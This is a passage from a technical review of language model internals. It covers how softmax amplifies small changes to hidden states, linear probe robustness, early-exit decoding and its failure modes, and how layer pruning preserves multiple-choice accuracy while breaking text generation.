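where Δz⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to z. Every token counts equally here. For probabilities, the same quantity is approximately Var_r(Δz)/(2T²), where the weights r are proportional to the squares of the probabilities. Squaring favors the leading tokens even more than p does. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, for example, the weights are about 99% and 1%.

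Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, with logits of typical size 3, and assigns nearly all the probability to "cup" (51%) and "glass" (49%). Lowering the logit of "cup" by 1 and raising that of "glass" by 1 reduces the probability of "cup" to about 12%. The cosine similarity between the old and new logit vectors is still above 0.999999, but for the probability vectors it is 0.79. The logit vector moves further in absolute terms (1.41 compared with 0.55), but that is only 0.1% of its length, while the probability vector moves by 77% of its length.

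The softmax increases the relative error mainly by removing the 149,998 irrelevant tokens that made it look small. Cosine similarity also understates the error because adding a large constant to every logit makes any two logit vectors point in more similar directions without changing the probabilities.

Whether the unembedding amplifies errors also depends on the measure. Du and colleagues call it the main stage of amplification because the difference between the two formats grew from 0.92 in the final hidden state to 4.63 in the logits. Most of that growth comes from the number of entries, which is 2,048 in TinyLlama's hidden state and 32,000 in its logit vector. The typical difference per entry grew only from 0.020 to 0.026. When He and colleagues measured the error relative to the magnitude of each vector, it shrank.

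Cosine similarity is a poor measure for deciding which layers a model can do without, though it is reasonable for search systems, which often compare the directions of whole vectors. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that removing a layer that barely changes the direction of the hidden state can reduce accuracy on a task from perfect to zero. KL divergence measures a change at the output more directly, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses it in place of ordinary distance when steering a model.

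### Directions that barely move the logits

A change that hardly moves the logits overall could still have a large effect on the prediction if only differences among probable tokens matter. Xu tested this in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu sorted the directions of the final hidden state by their singular values, divided them into twenty equal groups and focused on the group with the smallest values (the bottom 5%).

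Xu ran each model on 1,536 web texts of 128 tokens each and used 512 to calculate an average state. In the other 1,024, Xu replaced the part of the final state that lay in the bottom 5% of directions with the average for that part. For comparison, Xu did the same with random sets of the same number of directions, then scaled those changes to the same length as the bottom-5% changes. Xu kept the normalization scale fixed, so a change could not affect the output by altering the length of the state.

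In every model, the changes in the bottom 5% moved the logits only about a third to a half as far as random changes did. Yet on average they caused several times as much KL divergence, and they increased the loss on the actual next token several times as much. For most other groups, the ratio of the effect to the squared distance the logits moved was within about a factor of two of the ratio for random changes. Only the last few groups had a much larger ratio.

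A direction with a small singular value can still have a large effect on the choice between two likely tokens, because the singular value measures how much the vocabulary as a whole varies along that direction. Suppose that along one direction, the unembedding rows for "cup" and "glass" have entries of 0.5 and −0.5, and all 100,000 other tokens have 0. Along another direction, every token has an entry of either 0.1 or −0.1. A step of length 1 along the first direction changes the logit vector by a Euclidean norm of only 0.7, compared with 32 for the second. But the first step changes the gap between "cup" and "glass" by 1, while the second changes it by at most 0.2.

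Real unembeddings show a milder version of this. Xu took the difference between the rows of the two most probable tokens and calculated how much of its squared length lay in the bottom 5% of directions. The expected share for a random direction is 5%. The share was below 5% for two tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary, but several times as much for the two most probable tokens. Most of the increase also appeared in pairs of common tokens chosen without regard to the text, but the share for the most probable pair was 1.3 to 1.6 times higher still.

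Changing the temperature gave further evidence. A high temperature spreads probability over the vocabulary, so differences among the tokens that were originally most likely should matter less. At a temperature of 0.5, changes in the bottom 5% produced 3.6 to 10.4 times as much KL divergence as random changes. At a temperature of 8, they produced 0.09 to 0.30 times as much, close to the ratio of the squared distances that the logits moved.

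These results qualify the earlier claim that even a large step along a weak direction barely changes the logits. That is true of directions whose singular values are nearly zero, but the bottom 5% also includes stronger ones. In Xu's models, the average squared singular value in the bottom 5% was still 31% to 41% of the average over all directions. In the Qwen models, leaving the two or three directions closest to zero out of the bottom 5% increased the KL divergence from about four to about eight times that of random changes.

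The distinction matters for compression, which often discards the directions with the smallest singular values. When Xu removed the bottom 20% of directions from the unembedding, the loss increased by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than when Xu removed random directions. Choosing which directions to remove by their expected effect on the prediction led to a smaller increase than random removal. Xu didn't retrain the models afterward, though retraining might have repaired some of the damage.

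### Large effects in a minority of texts

The average effect in Xu's experiment comes mostly from a minority of texts. In the median text, changes in the bottom 5% increased the loss about as much as random changes did. The 10% of texts with the largest extra loss accounted for 63% to 115% of the total, depending on the model. The figure can exceed 100% because in many other texts the changes increased the loss less than random ones did.

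The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. The extra loss was larger in texts where more of the difference between the two leading tokens lay in the bottom 5% of directions. It was close to zero or negative where that share was below the 5% expected by chance. The importance of these directions can therefore range from almost none to decisive, depending on the text.

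Near ties don't fully explain this. The extra loss was larger where the model's original prediction was more confident. In eight of the ten models, when the top token changed, the runner-up replaced it less often than after random changes. One reason is that Xu's changes removed everything distinctive about a state in 5% of its directions, which could overturn a clear lead and so increase the loss more than reversing a near tie. Much of the probability also moved from the top two tokens to others.

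In another test, Xu paired each text with a second text whose most likely next token was the first text's second most likely, then replaced the bottom 5% of the first text's state with the same part of the second's. In nine models, the median replacement closed 15% to 54% of the gap between the two texts' preferences for these tokens, beyond what random replacements closed. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was 13% and not clearly different from zero. These directions thus contain some of the information from the text that separates the two candidate tokens, but usually not most of it.

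### Noise that a probe survives

A probe's decision also changes when a disturbance pushes the hidden state across a boundary, but that boundary may be much further away. Suppose the state is at distance m from the boundary, and Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The probability of crossing is

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. For two tokens, the boundary is where their logits are equal. Ignoring normalization, its distance from the state is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two unembedding rows.

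If that difference has a length of 1, the gap of 0.04 between "cup" and "glass" puts the state 0.04 from the boundary, and noise with σ = 0.1 reverses their order 34% of the time. A probe for whether the sentence is about a drink might have its boundary at a distance of 3, and the same noise would essentially never change the probe's result. The output layer isn't always this sensitive, since this noise would be very unlikely to displace a token with a lead of 5. On an ambiguous sentence, a probe's result could be as easy to flip as the choice between "cup" and "glass".

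Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured how much noise linear probes can tolerate. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the hidden states to find the critical noise, the level at which a probe's accuracy falls below 60% (guessing would give 50%). This is a lenient standard, since a probe may make many errors at lower noise levels. If every state were equally far from the probe's decision boundary, accuracy would fall to 60% only when the noise's standard deviation was about four times that distance.

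The same amount of noise can be large for one hidden state and small for another, because the size of hidden states differs between layers and changes during training. In 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, average probe accuracy across layers reached about 95% by training step 4,000 and then stayed nearly constant. Between that step and step 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which alone would suggest that the information became easier to disrupt. After Reblitz-Richardson scaled the states in each layer to a standard size, the average was almost flat, at 13.8 and 15.0 for the same two steps.

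Before the scaling, late layers appeared to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but the scaling reduced this ratio to about 2. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat even the remaining gap as a real difference in robustness, because the pattern of variation in hidden states also differs from layer to layer.

Probes with similar accuracy can differ in noise tolerance. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one OLMo checkpoint separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on ordinary text. The probes' best accuracy was 74% or 75% in each case, but they tolerated the least noise after training on the repeated statements. After correcting for the size of the hidden states, the difference in noise tolerance between the fables and the repeated statements was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

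These experiments don't measure how the same noise affects the model's tokens. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) comes closer, by testing 768 probes on hidden states from runs with different numerical settings. At the prompt, where the text was identical, probe accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. During generation, accuracy changed in 74% of comparisons, by up to 2.35 points, and changed more when more of the text differed. The rounding errors had little direct effect on the probes, but they changed some of the tokens, so the probes were then applied to hidden states from different text.

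Tolerance of random noise also doesn't guarantee tolerance of changes to the input, which can move the hidden state in a consistent direction. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes on prompts with ordinary typos. When the typos were concentrated in one place, a linear probe that used only the token ending the user's message lost 12 percentage points of performance, while probes that used the whole sequence lost at most 0.5. But when every second word contained a typo, one of the whole-sequence probes, a small neural network, lost 16.8 points, while the single-token probe lost 6.9.

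## Generating text from an unfinished state

A language model can run faster by taking the next token from a middle layer and skipping the layers above it. This method, called early exit, also tests output readiness directly, because the model has to continue from each token chosen this way, whereas a lens reads a state without changing the text.

Many early-exit systems apply a fitted map to the hidden state before the output layer, so they test whether a simple map can make the state ready for output. This is an easier condition to meet than output readiness.

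### How early exit works

In the system that Kaplan tested, the map is a fitted matrix like the one that translated layer 12 states, and the model's own weights stay the same. For each new token, the program takes these steps:

1. Run the layers up to the exit, such as layer 14 of 28.
2. Apply the map and then the model's own output layer.
3. If the most probable token has a probability above a threshold, such as 0.7, emit it.
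4. Otherwise, run the remaining layers and emit the full model's token.

When computation for a token stops at layer 14, its position has no keys or values in layers 15 to 28, but later tokens that run through those layers need to attend to it. The program fills in the missing cache entries by applying each upper layer's key and value matrices to the layer 14 state.

The right threshold depends heavily on the text. Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of early tokens were acceptable, meaning within the top 90% of the full model's probability. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic word problems, and 96% of tokens exited at layer 14. For explanations in Chinese it was 0.98, and only 8% of tokens exited at that layer.

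Checking the threshold takes a lot of computation because the program has to calculate every logit. It takes as much as 9.2 layers in a 24-layer model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.4 layers in a 28-layer model with 7 billion. Kaplan looked for a signal in the hidden state itself that would take less computation. How much the state had changed since the previous layer hardly predicted whether the early token was acceptable. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for the top token's probability. The output layer does better than the probe here, unlike in the counting failures, where a probe could decode more from a state than the output layer could. One likely reason is that confidence depends on the gaps between the few highest logits, which a linear probe can't compute.

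### The depth at which a token settles

Yang and colleagues call the first layer whose proposed token matches the full model's the earliest available depth. Their token readiness begins at a stable version of it:

stable depth = the smallest l for which layers l, l + 1, …, L all propose the full model's token

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) gives an example from Llama 1 7B, a 32-layer model, writing a Python function. The logit lens ranked "range" first as early as layer 7, dropped it from first place somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then ranked it first again. A program that stops at layer 7 can't check whether later layers would keep the same prediction. The word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers. Tokens in this example needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation.

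Yang and colleagues measured the stable depth in Llama-2-70B on math, coding and summarization prompts. Most tokens settled close to the last layer in the standard model, but many settled much earlier in a version trained for early exit.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested six models with a rule that exited once the similarity between a layer's logits and the final ones passed a threshold. No real system could use this rule, because it requires knowing the similarity in advance. With a loss of at most five percentage points of accuracy, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on multiple-choice questions and 2.1% on school math problems. Llama 3 8B could skip less than 0.2% on either, and the most any model could skip was 7.3%.

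These percentages are low partly because the rule used no fitted map, so a state had to be nearly output-ready already. The rule also compared logits by cosine similarity, which is a poor guide to whether the top token is the same. A rule that knew the final token might have skipped more. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit, but the 7.3% came from gpt-oss-20b, one of the newest models they tested.

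### Taking every token from layer 12

Text generated entirely from a middle layer can become incoherent even if most of that layer's tokens are acceptable. Kaplan generated text from layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen model and had the full model score it by perplexity, which is low when a model gives each token a high probability. If every token had a probability of one half, for example, the perplexity would be 2. The text from layer 12 had a perplexity of 178, compared with 1.70 for the full model's own text. The layer 12 text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens before degenerating.

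This collapse is more likely due to feedback than to missing cache entries, which the upper layers never needed because they never ran during generation. About three in ten tokens from layer 12 were unacceptable, and each one became context for the tokens after it. Kaplan had fitted the map to text written by the full model, so the map became less reliable as the text drifted away from what the full model would write, which led to more unacceptable tokens and further drift.

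To test this explanation, Kaplan took 2,494 positions from the degenerate text, recorded which token the full model would have chosen at each, and refitted the map on them. Perplexity fell to 16.0, but the text still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens. The refitted map apparently improved predictions on text that had already drifted but did little to prevent the first errors. If seven in ten tokens are acceptable and errors are independent, the chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row is about 6%.

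Kaplan concludes that the failure is structural and that a better-matched map can't fix it. The experiment only partly supports this, because 2,494 positions are few for fitting a matrix with about 800,000 parameters. Kaplan also refitted the map only once, although the new map produces different text, which would give a second refit different errors to learn from.

### Why 99% agreement is not enough

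Even a far more accurate exit would rarely reproduce a long text exactly. If each token has a 99% chance of matching the full model's token, and errors are independent, the chance that 200 tokens in a row all match is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

However, errors aren't independent, because they cluster at tokens the model is uncertain about. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. They fine-tuned it to produce a new token with only the last two passes, while earlier tokens kept cache entries from all four. On school math problems, 98.4% of tokens matched those produced with all four passes.

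Agreement was essentially perfect on the 68% of tokens where the full model gave its top choice a probability of at least 95%. It fell to 82.7% on the 6% of tokens where that probability was below 50%, and these tokens account for roughly two thirds of all mismatches.

The 13% figure can be too low if mismatches are concentrated in some texts. Suppose every token matches in half of the texts, while each token in the other half has a 98% chance of matching. The average agreement is still 99%, but 51% of the texts match from start to finish.

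The early-exit model continues the same text as the full model until the first token on which they differ. Because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, the two models then have different contexts, and an agreement rate measured on the full model's text no longer applies. The mismatch may be harmless, as when "glass" replaces "cup" in a sentence about milk, or it may ruin the answer.

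Small differences in agreement can therefore lead to large differences in accuracy. Jin and colleagues also had Ouro exit after its first two passes, with a cache from only those passes. Agreement fell from 98.4% to 95.4%, but accuracy on the math problems fell from 85.3% to 74.9%. They had trained this model to use the last passes, which puts early exit at a disadvantage. But in a separate one-pass test, a model trained specifically for early exit still had lower agreement, at 92.5% compared with 96.2%.

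### Sixty arithmetic problems

Kaplan tested three models on 60 arithmetic word problems, using an early exit halfway through the layers and the full model as a fallback. Without early exit, all three models solved every problem.

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Tokens exiting early | Threshold 0.85 | Tokens exiting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 55% | 11 | 46% |
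| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 69% | 34 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 78% | 40 | 74% |

Standard measures gave little indication of this. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kaplan reports a token-level agreement of 0.874 on arithmetic, the highest of the seven kinds of text. This is the share of acceptable tokens, not of exact matches. It covers every token from layer 14, and the share should be higher among tokens that pass a confidence threshold of 0.7, because acceptance rose with confidence. The generated text was still fairly fluent, with a perplexity of 3.55 compared with 1.33 for the full model's own text.

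Such averages can hide errors in the few tokens that determine the answer. A typical response has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five carry the answer. If those five are wrong and the other 195 match, agreement is still 97.5%. Kaplan adds that the measure is especially lenient just before a digit, where the full model may give several digits substantial probability. This argument is less convincing for models that solved every problem, since they probably gave most of the probability to the right digit.

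Isolated wrong digits probably don't explain all the wrong answers. One problem asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. With early exit, the response went wrong before it reached a number. It began with a garbled rule about dividing "the total sum of the units of measurement", then gave "Miles: 1000", and finally became repetitive. In a separate arithmetic test of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the same threshold, the text stayed coherent for a median of 56 tokens, much less than a full response. Many of the wrong answers may therefore have come from a gradual loss of coherence.

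The scoring may also exaggerate the loss. Kaplan counted an answer as correct if the right number was among the last three in the response, so a correct calculation followed by three or more other numbers would count as wrong. Using the full model for digits and early exit for everything else would show how much of the loss comes from the digits alone.

These errors are easy to detect in arithmetic because each problem has one right answer. A wrong date in an explanation of the Roman Empire's decline would also barely change the averages, but an automatic check would probably miss it.

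### Filling the gaps in the cache

When only some tokens exit early, the missing cache entries become a problem of their own. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four existing solutions:

| Method | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Compute the missing entries when a later token needs them | Gives back much of the time saved |
| Never let a token exit later than the one before it | Limits which tokens can use the upper layers |
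| Compute the entries from the exit layer's state, as Kaplan did | Entries are only approximate |
| Hide tokens with missing entries from the upper layers | Upper layers lose part of the context |

At equal accuracy on Llama 3.2 1B, hiding tokens required running more layers to compensate for the lost context. Using approximate entries gave less speedup than restricting the order of exits.

The share of tokens that exit early can therefore be a poor guide to speed. In *TIDE* (2026), 99% of generated tokens exited early, but tokens per second rose by at most 8.1%. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that filling in the cache can use up the entire saving as the output gets longer, and does not claim a speedup for outputs of more than one token.

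Shen and Zou send each exiting token through compressed copies of the remaining layers, with weights stored in 4 bits. These copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals and also produce the missing cache entries. In Llama 3.2 1B, tokens left the original layers after an average of 3.8 out of 16, and 98% of next tokens matched the full model's. The compressed layers still do the rest of the conversion, so this result doesn't mean that layer 4 is nearly output-ready. Even with 98% agreement, accuracy on school math problems fell from 33.5% to 29.3%, a loss of one correct answer in eight. Across four models, generation was 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast.

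The missing entries can also be computed exactly without adding much time. *SPAR-K* (2026), a method for models that generate speech, saves the states of tokens that exit early. At the next scheduled full-depth step, it runs all of them through the upper layers together. When a model serves one user, loading the weights usually takes longer than the calculations, so processing a few extra tokens adds little time.

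Kaplan reports a similar result from later measurements. When every token exited halfway through the model, errors in the approximate cache built up over long responses and lowered their quality. Periodically running the most recent tokens through the full model restored much of the lost quality, and each pass took about as long as generating one token. Such a pass corrects the cache but doesn't change tokens already generated.

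### Using the full model as a check

Which tokens get the full model matters as much as how many do. Kaplan compared the confidence threshold with a fixed schedule that used the full model for every second or fourth token. At half the full model's compute, perplexity was 14.4 with the schedule and 3.2 with the threshold. A fixed schedule may generate an uncertain token from the middle layer and use the full model for an easy one.

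The quality of the text is sensitive to the threshold, however. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model extracted facts from short passages, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.7 raised perplexity from 4.23 to 17.34 and cut the median coherent length from 36 tokens to 8. The speedups are also modest. On a laptop, Kaplan measured speedups of 1.12 to 1.35 times when 26% to 60% of tokens exited early.

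*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that at early exits with trained output layers in Mistral 7B, a high probability didn't reliably mean that the token was correct on new text. Stopping when the probability passed a threshold saved 6.4% to 26.9% of the computation but significantly increased perplexity.

A safer method treats early tokens as drafts. In LayerSkip, the lower layers generate several tokens, and the remaining layers then check them all in one pass. The program keeps the drafts up to the first disagreement and replaces the wrong token with the full model's choice. This removes draft errors from the context before they can lead to further errors. Elhoushi and colleagues measured speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times.

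Rejected drafts waste computation. Yang and colleagues describe a 20-layer model whose prediction for a token settles at layer 8. Exiting at layer 15 wastes seven layers. Exiting at layer 4 may give a wrong token, and the model must then run all 20 layers and discard the work from the draft's four layers, along with any later drafts based on that token. They try several exits in parallel and keep the work from the shallowest one whose token matches the full model's. This always gives the full model's output, but each exit needs its own GPU, and their tests used up to eight.

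Jin and colleagues sped up Ouro by a factor of 5.2 while keeping the same output as all four passes, apart from rounding. Most of the speedup came from checking blocks of tokens together, since the same block method with all four passes was only about a fifth slower.

### Training earlier layers to be ready

The methods so far leave the middle layers as they are. LayerSkip also changes how the model learns. During training, the program skips layers at random, upper ones more often, and applies the output layer to the states of other layers besides the last. The loss is a weighted sum of the prediction errors at these layers, with more weight on later ones:

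loss = e(1) × error at layer 1 + … + e(L) × error at layer L

Elhoushi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on another 419 billion tokens. The perplexities here are for Wikipedia text, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Layer 16, before | Layer 16, after | Last layer, before | Last layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
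| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 27.6 | 38.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0 | 14.8 | 65.5 | 62.5 |

Layer 16 became far better at predicting text, but it still answered few trivia questions. Besides converting answers into the right format, the upper layers may also retrieve facts that layer 16 doesn't yet contain, and changing the output format can't supply those facts.

The full model also got worse at some tasks. Its accuracy on school math problems fell from 54.2% to 45.0%. Some of the decline could come from the new training data, because the comparison is with the original model, not one trained on the same data without early exits. Llama 2 models declined less, perhaps because their middle layers started out much closer to the output format.

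Training only the exits avoids this problem but is less effective. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that a trained output layer at block 15 of Mistral 7B raised agreement with the full model from 5.5% to 30.2%. More extensive fine-tuning of three models raised agreement to 35–53%. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) finds that training intermediate exits to imitate the model's final output improves the exits further.

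Lorenc, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *N-vium*, instead built early exits into a model from the start of its training. At each of four exits, a small network decides how likely the model is to stop there. The model's output is then a weighted mixture of the predictions at all four:

π = p(1)π(1) + p(2)π(2) + p(3)π(3) + p(4)π(4)

Here π(k) is the distribution over tokens at exit k, and p(k) is the probability of stopping there. Training optimizes the mixture of these distributions, so a token from an early exit is a proper sample from the trained model, not an approximation of the last layer's output. The program computes the skipped cache entries later, together with those of other tokens.

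This 1.5-billion-parameter model was 57.9% faster than an ordinary one and had a slightly lower perplexity, 11.56 compared with 11.63. Training takes more computation because the model computes a full set of logits at every exit. In a stricter test, Lorenc and colleagues compared two smaller models with shallower ordinary models that ran at the same speed and used the same training computation. A 36-layer model with exits reached a perplexity of 16.25, and an ordinary 26-layer model reached 16.51. Simply training a shallower model for longer therefore provides much of the benefit.

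The method also failed when Lorenc and colleagues added it to an already trained model, Llama-3.2-1B. During fine-tuning, the probability of stopping early fell toward zero, until every token went through all the layers. They attribute this to the lack of useful predictions in the middle layers. One pass over a fine-tuning dataset may have been too little to create them. They tested the models trained from scratch only on multiple-choice benchmarks, which wouldn't reveal the kind of loss Kaplan found when models had to write out a calculation.

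## Removing layers: classification survives, generation fails

Early exit skips the upper layers for some tokens, whereas layer pruning permanently removes layers for every token, including those in the prompt. The layers above the removed ones still run, but on input unlike anything they received in training. A common method, Block Influence, removes the layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input.

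Models with some layers removed often keep most of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests but fail when they have to write an answer. One explanation is that generation is more sensitive to small errors, which then compound as the model writes. Another is that the removed layers performed computations the answer depends on, such as arithmetic.

### What each task needs from a hidden state

A search system can use a language model to turn a query and each document into vectors, which it takes from the final hidden states. It then ranks the documents by

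cos(h(query), h(document))

Ranking documents against a query doesn't use the unembedding, so the hidden states don't have to be output-ready. If pruning shifts the query and document states in much the same way, the ranking may hardly change.

A multiple-choice test usually compares the scores of only a few tokens, such as A, B, C and D. The model passes if the right letter scores higher than the other three, even if another token, such as "The", scores higher than all four.

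He and colleagues found that on multiple-choice prompts, the option letters were usually not among the most probable tokens of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing eight attention layers changed the probabilities of the top tokens considerably, but the same letter often remained the most probable of the four. They attribute this to the small shifts in probability among unlikely tokens. That explanation is incomplete, because a token with a probability of 0.01% can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. The order of the letters depends on the differences between their logits, and those differences often survived.

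Some tests fall between multiple choice and generation. HellaSwag, for example, tests whether a model can identify which of four endings fits a passage. The scoring program adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each ending. The whole vocabulary affects these probabilities through the softmax, but the program supplies the text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

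### Mistral without eight attention or MLP layers

He et al. removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct without retraining it. They did the same to E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral trained for search.

| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 13 tests (E5-Mistral) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Multiple choice, 5 tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
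| Generation, 5 tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0 |
| Short factual answers (NQ-Open) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

The generation average includes the last two rows. Guessing would average about 40% on the five multiple-choice tests, so those scores slightly overstate performance. The model without eight MLP layers keeps 83% of the full model's advantage over guessing but less than 4% of its generation score, so guessing explains only a small part of the contrast.

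Removing eight MLP layers took out 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 0.3 billion for attention, so the table doesn't show that generation depends more on MLPs for a given amount of computation. Unlike generation, retrieval gets worse when attention layers are removed than when MLP layers are. This may be because a search vector has to combine information from the whole text, which only attention can do.

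The NQ-Open result is hard to explain by a slow build-up of errors, because the answers are only a few words long. But a model that gives the right answer and then fails to stop may also be marked wrong, so the score doesn't prove that the model has lost the facts.

### The same questions scored in different ways

The generation tests may be harder than the multiple-choice tests. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, avoided this problem by scoring one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, in several ways after removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they compared the likelihoods of the answer options, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. Removing middle and upper layers also caused large drops in score when the models had to write until they reached an answer.

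The difficulty of the questions can't explain this difference. Song and colleagues attribute it to reasoning and coherence over long stretches of text, but a written answer can also be marked wrong because the scoring program can't find the chosen letter in it.

An earlier experiment on a larger model suggests the opposite. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested whether pruning mainly harms reasoning or answers that take many tokens to write. They had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers. Its GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as they removed any. Writing many tokens was therefore not enough to make the pruned model fail, and it failed on HellaSwag without writing anything.

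Gromov and colleagues call this initial evidence that the deeper layers serve reasoning. The evidence is weak, because having the full model write out its reasoning lowered its MMLU score from about 69% to 43%. If the reasoning wasn't helping, damaging it might not affect the final answer letter. The HellaSwag result also differs from that of Song and colleagues, who found that removing middle or later layers of Llama-3.1-8B had almost no effect on HellaSwag performance.

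### How the outputs drift apart

He and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without eight of its attention layers, token by token, as it generated text. The prompt was a word problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The two models' final states, logits and probabilities were much more similar at the first generated token than at later ones, and the KL divergence between their outputs started low and then rose sharply.

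Attention gives pruning errors two ways to spread from earlier positions. Write α(i) for the weight that attention gives to position i, v(i) for the value it receives from there, and Δ for the change due to pruning. Then, to first order,

change in attention output ≈ sum of α(i) Δv(i) + sum of Δα(i) v(i)

The first sum covers wrong content at earlier positions, and the second covers attention to the wrong positions. These errors stop changing for the prompt once the model has processed it, but for generated text they can grow with every token, because the two models also start to receive different words as input.

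The pruned model's answer began with "Let's denote the number of clips" and soon turned into a jumble of letters, digits and symbols. When eight MLP layers were removed instead, the model ended up repeating "your and your".

A rising divergence doesn't necessarily mean the model is damaged, though. With only four attention layers removed, Qwen solved the problem correctly in slightly different words, which would also make its later next-token probabilities differ from the full model's. Giving both models the same text and comparing them at every position would separate the error at each step from the effect of different wording. He and colleagues used the same text for both models when they removed single layers, but not in this comparison, which also used only one prompt.

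### Arithmetic in a single token

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested pruned models on sums with one-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" The first test compared only the scores of the ten digits, so no other token could be chosen. The second let the model write its answer freely. The third used 200 short Python expressions, each missing one closing bracket that the model had to supply.

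They used Block Influence to choose seven of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removed them, and fine-tuned the pruned model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Arithmetic, one digit | Arithmetic, written answer | Missing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 96 | 80 | 85 |
| Pruned | 37 | 22 | 40 |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 74 | 59 | 49.5 |

Pruning lowered the score by 59 points when the model only had to rank ten digits and by 58 points when it had to write the answer. On this task, almost all of the loss therefore arose before the model could build on its own errors. Errors have more room to accumulate in longer answers, so this comparison doesn't rule out accumulation having a larger effect there.

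The result is also evidence against the idea that pruned models do well on multiple-choice tests because they choose among only a few tokens. Ten digits are nearly as small a group as four letters, but pruning did not preserve their ranking. The difference may be that lower layers have already retrieved the fact needed to choose the capital of France from a list, while the sum requires two operations in sequence.

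The bracket test is harder to interpret. If the pruned model always answered with one of the three kinds of closing bracket, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so its 40% accuracy may reflect almost no ability.

### Fluent text with wrong answers

Repetition is the most obvious fault in a pruned model's writing, but it doesn't account for most wrong answers. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models. Removing the layers that most reduced Qwen's and Llama's math and coding scores usually left the text fluent. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made the text far more repetitive without a matching drop in scores, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept writing.

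*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied much longer answers. It counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, removing one layer chosen by Block Influence raised the share of looping answers from 30% to 83%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions eliminated the looping but didn't restore the model's accuracy.

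One competition problem is to find the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n. The pruned model correctly considered 17, then kept repeating one statement about it. After fine-tuning, it wrote a tidy solution but gave the wrong answer, 11.

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent loops by changing how the program picks tokens. In Qwen3-8B with one layer removed, a strong penalty on repeated tokens cut accuracy on competition problems from 47.8% to 12.2%, probably because a correct calculation often has to repeat the same numbers and symbols.

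Some of the fluent but wrong answers contain calculation errors. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a pruned model correctly works out that a farmer has 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day. It then writes 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192.

To find out how common such errors are, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and fine-tuned one. The number of answers with only calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while the number with only logic errors hardly changed, from 67 to 66. They conclude that calculation errors account for a larger share of failures after pruning and fine-tuning.

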